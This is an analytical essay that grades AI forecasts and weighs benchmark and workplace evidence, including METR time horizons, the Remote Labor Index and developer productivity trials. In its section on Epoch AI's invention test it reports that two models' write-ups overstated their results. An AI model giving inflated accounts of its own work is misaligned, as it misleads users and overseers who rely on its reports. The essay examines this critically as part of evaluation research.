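Most listeners would take "the code" to mean code in general, and in that sense the forecast failed badly. Google told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code. Google builds some of the best models and had an incentive to quote a high figure, so the share at an ordinary bank or insurer was presumably lower.

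At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Amodei defended the forecast, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that "at Anthropic" was added to the claim only after the deadline had passed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the figure held even for Anthropic as a whole. Taylor graded the forecast as false "in the relevant sense" and argued that the number of lines is the wrong measure.

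Anthropic's later figures support the doubters. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, up from single digits in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). If the share had already passed 90% the previous autumn, Anthropic would be unlikely to announce "more than 80%" in the spring unless it had changed what it was counting. Perhaps Amodei's October figure included throwaway scripts and experiments that never reached the main product. So even at Anthropic, AI was probably not writing "essentially all" of the code by March 2026.

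In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. It also reported that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a single change or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code goes into use without people editing it.

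The missing definition matters because the two figures are hard to reconcile. If people still wrote 10% of the code and each engineer's total was 45 times the 2024 level, the average engineer would be writing by hand about 4.5 times the average engineer's entire output in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code. That can't be right if engineers increasingly direct and review Claude instead of writing line by line, as described in the prospectus. For engineers to write only as much by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. So either Claude writes well over 90% of the code, or Anthropic measures contributions by something other than the volume of code.

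Amodei's prediction was wrong for the world's code. For Anthropic's own code, it was probably wrong in September 2025 and right by September 2026, 18 months after he made it. Anthropic is about the most favourable case, since it makes the tool and its staff are among the heaviest users.

Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would be weaker evidence about programmers' jobs than it seems. Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. AI's share of the code can also rise without AI replacing anybody's work. If ten people write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI writes 90% of the code.

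In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic added that it could "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, as Notimérica's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company based this forecast partly on models it expects to build, and warned that it might recognise such an acceleration only after it had happened. "Imminently" has the same weakness as "close", but this forecast at least refers to a written threshold.

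### When a chief executive says "six months"

Todd thinks such forecasts deserve more respect than they get. In his view, company leaders were about the only people too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and only slightly. Someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Almost everyone else expected too little progress, including AI researchers and, by a wider margin, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts about world events.

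The 90% forecast just about fits that rule, but only when tested against Anthropic's code. What Schmidt predicted within twelve months took about fourteen, and OpenAI announced its intern on time. Altman's agents had arrived in software by the end of 2025 but had further to go in other fields.

The rule is forgiving, though, since a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of three and still be judged favorably. It is also unclear how to apply it to longer forecasts. "Two years" means two to six years if leaders are late by up to a factor of three, but two to three years if they are late by up to twelve months. Todd's data cover too short a period to show which reading is better. The rule would also have failed in earlier decades, since Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true.

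Todd's verdict also depends on his choice of measures, mainly benchmark scores, companies' revenue and mathematical results, which all grew quickly. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. "Underestimated" is therefore a fair description of forecasts about what AI can do and how much money it makes, but nobody has shown that people underestimated its effect on the wider economy.

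Even on benchmarks, forecasters have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a survey in which people expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best system reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the typical forecast in the same survey was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and much too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

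Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he writes a newsletter about the subject. A finding that progress beat expectations makes that article look better. But he also reports his own failed forecasts. Of the five formal forecasts he could check, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had also put the chance of AI solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027 at 7%, which he calls "woefully off". Admitting these errors makes his account more believable, although he still chose which statements by company leaders to check.

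### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

Few forecasts have been as detailed as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario describes AI's progress month by month, until AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. It includes many numbers that people can check, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, did so with his co-author Lifland in February 2026.

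They compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If an event they had expected after six months took twelve, the pace was 50%. By the end of 2025, the quantities they measured had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, an event the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, in December 2027. At 65%, it would happen in about May 2028.

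The average covers big differences between measures. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. But the authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and it reached only 74.5%. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research also fell behind, mainly because they decided they had set the starting point too high.

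Predictions about time horizons were harder to grade because the published graph of them contained an error. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, but at 104% when measured against a curve that the forecasting model actually implied.

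The average also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped theirs into categories before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the categories, and the choice makes their own scenario look worse, so it probably wasn't self-serving. Still, they were grading their own scenario. Todd's figure of 70% to 90% isn't an independent check either, because he took it from the same team's later update.

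People also disagree about whether 75% counts as a miss. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Because delays have no upper limit, someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come after it. On that view, the authors expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. They added a prominent note about this in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a prediction.

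A pace of 75% would be impressive for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, but so far it covers only the less surprising part, in which benchmark scores, revenue and computing power keep growing. The predicted date for the most startling part, where AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within months, hasn't arrived. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't simply extrapolate from the current pace to predict when that part would happen. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

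### Sceptics who were wrong

People who say that AI will disappoint also make forecasts, which get less scrutiny. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the software engineer Dan Luu examines the predictions of Ed Zitron, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu cites a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew quickly.

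Luu thinks Zitron's argument that Meta was dying was bad, not merely unlucky. Zitron relied on another firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline and its profits were rising sharply. But Zitron gave no date, and Luu concedes that a defender could say Meta is dying and hasn't died yet. Without a deadline, a sceptic's prediction is as hard to disprove as an enthusiast's. Luu says he has no strong position for or against AI progress and no special financial stake in it, though he has said for years that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers.

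Other sceptics made predictions specific enough to be clearly wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in early 2023 that no AI would get an A on most of his exams before 2029, and OpenAI's GPT-4 earned an A on one within months. Taylor, the grader, admits that she underestimated AI when she expected it to keep struggling with a kind of word puzzle.

Sceptics may look more reliable than they are because people overlook how safe some of their forecasts are. Someone who predicts every year that AGI won't arrive within twelve months will build up an excellent record, but their only mistake will come in the year when an accurate forecast matters most.

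### Who chooses the claims, and who grades them?

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 missed predictions from 30 people since 1950, including six from Elon Musk. The list shows that forecasters have often been wrong, but it can't show how often they are right, because it leaves out the predictions that came true.

AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, but it selects for "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked one as a hit. Muehlhauser's history suggests that loud predictions are bolder than what most researchers believe, so the 20% hit rate probably understates how well the field forecasts. Five forecasts is also a very small sample. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the site's verdicts. The verdicts may well be fair, but the models can only apply the test that the site gives them, as with Hinton's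 forecast about radiologists.

Another problem is that the Ledger's single hit overstates what was predicted. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's system did. But Yudkowsky hadn't said that it would happen. In a disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, he put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at about 8%, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer.

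Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also leaves out how wrong they were. Taylor's collection includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI model from a particular OpenAI series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked it false, but OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to such a problem about eight months after the deadline. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected to wait until about 2054 for such a solution, so McLau's forecast would have been a far better guide for planning.

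Taylor graded twelve forecasts about 2025. She marked Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks as fully correct and one other as partly correct. Nine of the ten failures expected too much of AI. This is weaker evidence against optimists in general than it may seem, because Taylor warns that people who make striking forecasts about the next year or two tend to be those who expect striking things. She also calls her collection a convenience sample. It includes both chief executives and anonymous accounts on X, one of which predicted that a single product would replace half of all white-collar jobs in six months.

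The best way to avoid picking claims to suit a conclusion is to publish a list of predictions in advance and grade all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with predictions for the coming year. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The latest ten did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich's team grades its own predictions, and a success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The team says that many were of unlikely events, and that it could have scored well every year by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

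## What do benchmark results say about such a claim?

Benchmarks help show how far today's systems are from doing whatever a user asks. The most quoted one comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. Hours are easier to relate to a user's request than a percentage score on a test of fixing software bugs.

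### Measuring a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. The original set had 170, nearly all in software and machine learning (Kwa, West et al., *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One of the shortest is picking out the shell script from four files, which takes a person about three seconds. Another is writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the longer tasks is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours).

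Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then did timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then tries every task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each try as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If a task takes a skilled person a time t, the model's chance of success is

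p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. For a task of length h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two raises the odds of failure by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

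The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate, p. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) states the formula as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model has an h of eight hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is two hours, because 1/p − 1 is a quarter when p is 0.8. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

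At its 50% time horizon, a model tends to pass about half of the tasks every time and fail the rest every time, rather than having an even chance on each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every try at a task or failed every one. The standard curve would predict about 60% if the tries were independent. A user whose request fails will therefore usually gain little by asking again.

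### Where the horizons are now

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months in between. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were now doubling faster, about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

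The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They do less well where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models are behind on this kind of work but perhaps not permanently limited.

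In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explained that a horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours, because the model usually works much faster than a person. It also doesn't mean that a manager can safely hand over any shorter job, because some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

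The estimates are imprecise too. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer, partly because the models' vision was poor. In its note, METR put one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

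How long a task takes depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a 27-hour task might take somebody who already knows the code between an hour and a half and five and a half hours. For the clinic that wants a booking system, comparing the AI with an outsider is fair if it would otherwise hire one.

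Errors in estimating how long tasks take people have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, redid the calculation allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. But that is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift a forecast by a little over four months.

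### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until around October 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

Under the middle reading of Altman's genie statement, AI would have to complete shorter tasks but more reliably. By 31 July 2028, it would have to complete tasks that take a month of work, or about 167 hours, with 95% success. The table adds that target, and its last row assumes that 80% horizons are still a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

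| Target | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, half the time | 167 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A year's work, half the time | 2,000 hours | 6.2 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| A month's work, 95% of the time | About 5,100 hours | 7.6 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

On these assumptions, doing a month's work 19 times out of 20 is harder than doing a year's work half the time. Even at the faster rate, AI would miss the July 2028 deadline by more than six months. The last row is the least certain because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The middle reading would also include many jobs shorter than a month, which are easier.

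The trend may not continue at either rate. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) found that steady exponential growth and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well but give quite different forecasts. Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR ignored how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If Moss is right, reliable month-long work is further off than the table suggests.

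Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for the models, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their data stopped at tasks of about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could rise slowly or sharply, so the next few doublings in task length might be very easy or unusually hard.

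If the faster date is right, in October 2028 a model would complete about half of a set of year-long software tasks that a computer can mark. That would be extraordinary, and Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out that even a one-month horizon at 50% would transform society. But the result wouldn't show that the model could do the other half, work that no program can mark, or physical work such as mending roofs. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues.

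It would also be hard to confirm the date when AI reached a one-year horizon. Timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours of work, or about a hundred working years. Anyone who announces a one-year horizon in 2028 will almost certainly be relying on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

### Freelance projects, easy questions and an invention

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent scored 2.5%.

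Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. A client who used Fable for every project would still be disappointed with more than half of the results, and the middle reading requires 95%. Still, this is one of the few benchmarks that cover long, paid projects outside programming, and the top score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. Freelance projects suit AI in one respect, because the client has already written down what he wants.

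*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) instead tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

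The exam is somewhat unfair to AI, because its makers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. Models would score higher on a random sample of easy questions. But the worst cases matter most for a promise about "any" wish, and these models were unreliable on about one easy question in seven. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide how badly it can fail.

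Some requests to an AI assistant require a new idea. The research group Epoch AI tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, which would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to handle almost any request, because a user who can't judge the work has to rely on the report.

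It was a single invention, and most human researchers presumably wouldn't have come up with it either. The result is decent evidence that those two models couldn't replace a very good AI researcher, but weak evidence about newer models.

### A very high ceiling

A mathematical proof from 2026 counts against concluding from these results that AI can't have new ideas. On 8 September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem that made Schmidt's forecast look so good. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the AI proved that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

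The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to people, but not whether the theorems are true, since computers can check both proofs.

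In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Later that month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation. Dozens of agents at the company Axiom Math took 24 days to convert the roughly 15,000-page human proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer could check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company's account, reports that the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

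The best evidence for Altman's statement is that AI, judged by the hardest thing it has done, is already beyond nearly every human mathematician. In 2024, most experts would have ranked a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem among the least likely things for an AI to achieve soon.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. If 10,000 agents work independently, each with a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A proof checker can then find the correct proofs among thousands of failed attempts. Real agents share their work, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how agents that nearly always fail can still produce an impressive result.

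This doesn't work for the tenant who wants to know whether her landlord can evict her. If 10,000 agents gave her 10,000 legal opinions, she would have no program to check which was right. Most users also couldn't afford that many agents. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, they put in a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 working years.

### Between a score and a claim

A high score can mislead even when nobody has cheated. One common reason is contamination, which means that the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. In Epoch AI's invention test, two newer models did better than the first two, but they had already been exposed to the human method in training, so nobody can tell how much they would have invented without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation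 RAND, found evidence of contamination across widely used tests. It recommends private test sets and questions that change every month.

Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, as do AI companies, because human judges are slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good mark, so any task a program can grade can also become training material. METR acknowledged in its January note that this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, it found one on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

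*How to game the METR plot* (2025) applied this complaint to time horizons. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon a good deal. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were training their models to do. The post doesn't accuse the companies of aiming at METR's graph, and they had good commercial reasons to want those skills. But a horizon that grew because of practice on such tasks would be little evidence that a model could handle a conveyancing dispute.

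Developers often test their own models. Anthropic published the 41.3% for its own model and the lower scores for its rival's. There is no sign that it did anything improper, and Anthropic's other model in the table did no better than OpenAI's. But a developer chooses how long its model may spend on a problem, which tools it can use and which results to announce, and any of these choices can affect the published scores. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to pay for continuous testing outside the companies.

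Even a clean, independent test may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A test called "reasoning" might mostly measure memory, and a test of "software engineering" might leave out the meetings where people decide what to build. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting METR's graph online as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph shows success on software tasks, which are only part of even a programmer's job.

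Some comparisons suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI found that a model's chance of completing a freelance software job was unrelated to the job's price, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

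Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of horizon probably measure task length differently. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, and METR timed outsiders, then METR's finding that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long could account for much of the gap. Naam's benchmark figures are also projections from other scores, which may account for some of it. The remaining gap is probably still large enough to be wary of reading "27 hours" as 27 hours of an employee's work.

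### An audit of the evidence

Forecasters often predict dates by extrapolating trends in benchmark results. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether the public evidence can support such extrapolations. He had set out to make his own forecast but found that the data weren't good enough. He audited 62 AI systems, using evidence available up to 12 August 2026, and identified three bottlenecks.

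First, the figures forecasters want to connect are rarely available for the same system. Many forecasters assume that more computing power in training produces more capable AI. To test that with time horizons, they need both the training computing power and the time horizon of each system, and Costa found both for only seven of the 62. Companies with closed models usually don't disclose the computing power, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon.

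Changes in the tests cause the second bottleneck. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) reported the same doubling time since 2019, 196 days, but had to reuse the old results for models from before 2023. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If a series of models had a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks, the same models would therefore have one of about 5.8 months on the new tasks.

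METR has since changed its tasks again, so the test could account for part of the apparent speed-up to 3.6 months, but probably not most of it. The January change accounts for a drop from 7 months to 5.8, or to about 5 at the edge of Costa's margin of error. Seven models are too few to say much more. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models.

The third bottleneck is that most of the evidence comes from one source. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, most of the evidence shares the flaw. The 73.2% figure probably overstates the problem, because the audit counts each of the 26 systems METR tested twice, once at 50% success and once at 80%, and METR warns that the two horizons aren't fully independent. Counting each system once would still leave a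 single non-profit supplying 26 of 45 measurements, or 58%.

Costa chose the 62 systems himself and doesn't present them as a complete list. He doesn't think forecasting is hopeless, but he wants forecasters to say which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions and how many independent sources they had. Few people who share METR's graph do any of this.

### Tests that fell early

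Nearly all of these objections are reasons to discount high scores, but people who relied on low scores have often been wrong too. In October 2025, the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index was a good argument that AI couldn't do real work, but that argument held up for only a few months. Low scores on FrontierMath's hard problems didn't last much longer.

Test makers have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in the middle of 2029. At the current pace, it will do so in September 2027. METR tries to write tasks that models will manage only in a year or two, but by February 2026, soon after it had enlarged its task set, the best models were already close to the limit of what it could measure. METR (2026) reported that month that it was planning harder tasks. Sarma and colleagues found that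 leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

The best-known results are partly selected for fast progress, because a test that AI beats in a year makes news and one on which scores barely move tends to be forgotten. Companies also work hardest on the famous tests. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one test in which models had no outside tools, though it had little data. AI also progressed more slowly on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than forecasters expected.

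A low score on a new benchmark is poor evidence that AI will still be failing it in two years. It is harder to know whether the same holds for work that is hard to score. The most encouraging evidence for optimists comes from Kwa and colleagues, who rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidy ones. However, all of those tasks still had a scoring rule, which is usually missing from the things people would ask of a near-omnipotent assistant.

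## What happens when the systems are put to work?

Most real work has no scoring rule, but researchers can still compare people who use AI with people who don't. Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence because they assign access to AI at random. Studies that follow the same workers before and after they start using AI provide the next strongest. Companies' figures about their own staff are weaker evidence, although they often cover newer models than outside researchers can study.

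### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI programming tools that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR gave 16 developers 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

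The slowdown is out of date, since the developers mostly used models that are now several generations old. But they misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 39 percentage points, even though they had only just finished the work, so a survey in which staff say that AI makes them faster is weak evidence.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the result with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the newcomers, but both margins of error included no effect. When METR (2026) published these figures in February, it warned that they were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

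Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts the time for two of them by 90% but makes no difference to the other eight. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will show no effect from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more of the people who disliked working without AI.

A study at a single company avoided this problem because nobody had to give up AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The firm would measure output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3,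 so output by this measure had doubled by the tenth month.

He and colleagues don't credit AI with all of that. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then compared that change with the change for coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same that month. By that method, AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. Since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, nobody can be sure how much of the gain it caused.

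The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests that added new features roughly doubled. Gains were 44% in newer code but 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been chance, so a hospital with thirty-year-old software should probably expect less. The firm also paid for as much AI as anybody wanted, and He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

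The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They looked back a year because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. They then measured changes in several kinds of output, from lines of code to releases, which are finished versions that users can install.

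| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with autocomplete and both kinds of AI agent, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could truthfully advertise the first row, and a customer waiting for new software would notice only the last.

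### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, combine it with everyone else's and support the people who use it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests more than tripled as the company grew, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. As AI reviewers took over much of the checking, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

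Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, which is encouraging. Either the missing reviews would have caught few problems, or some of those problems haven't been found yet.

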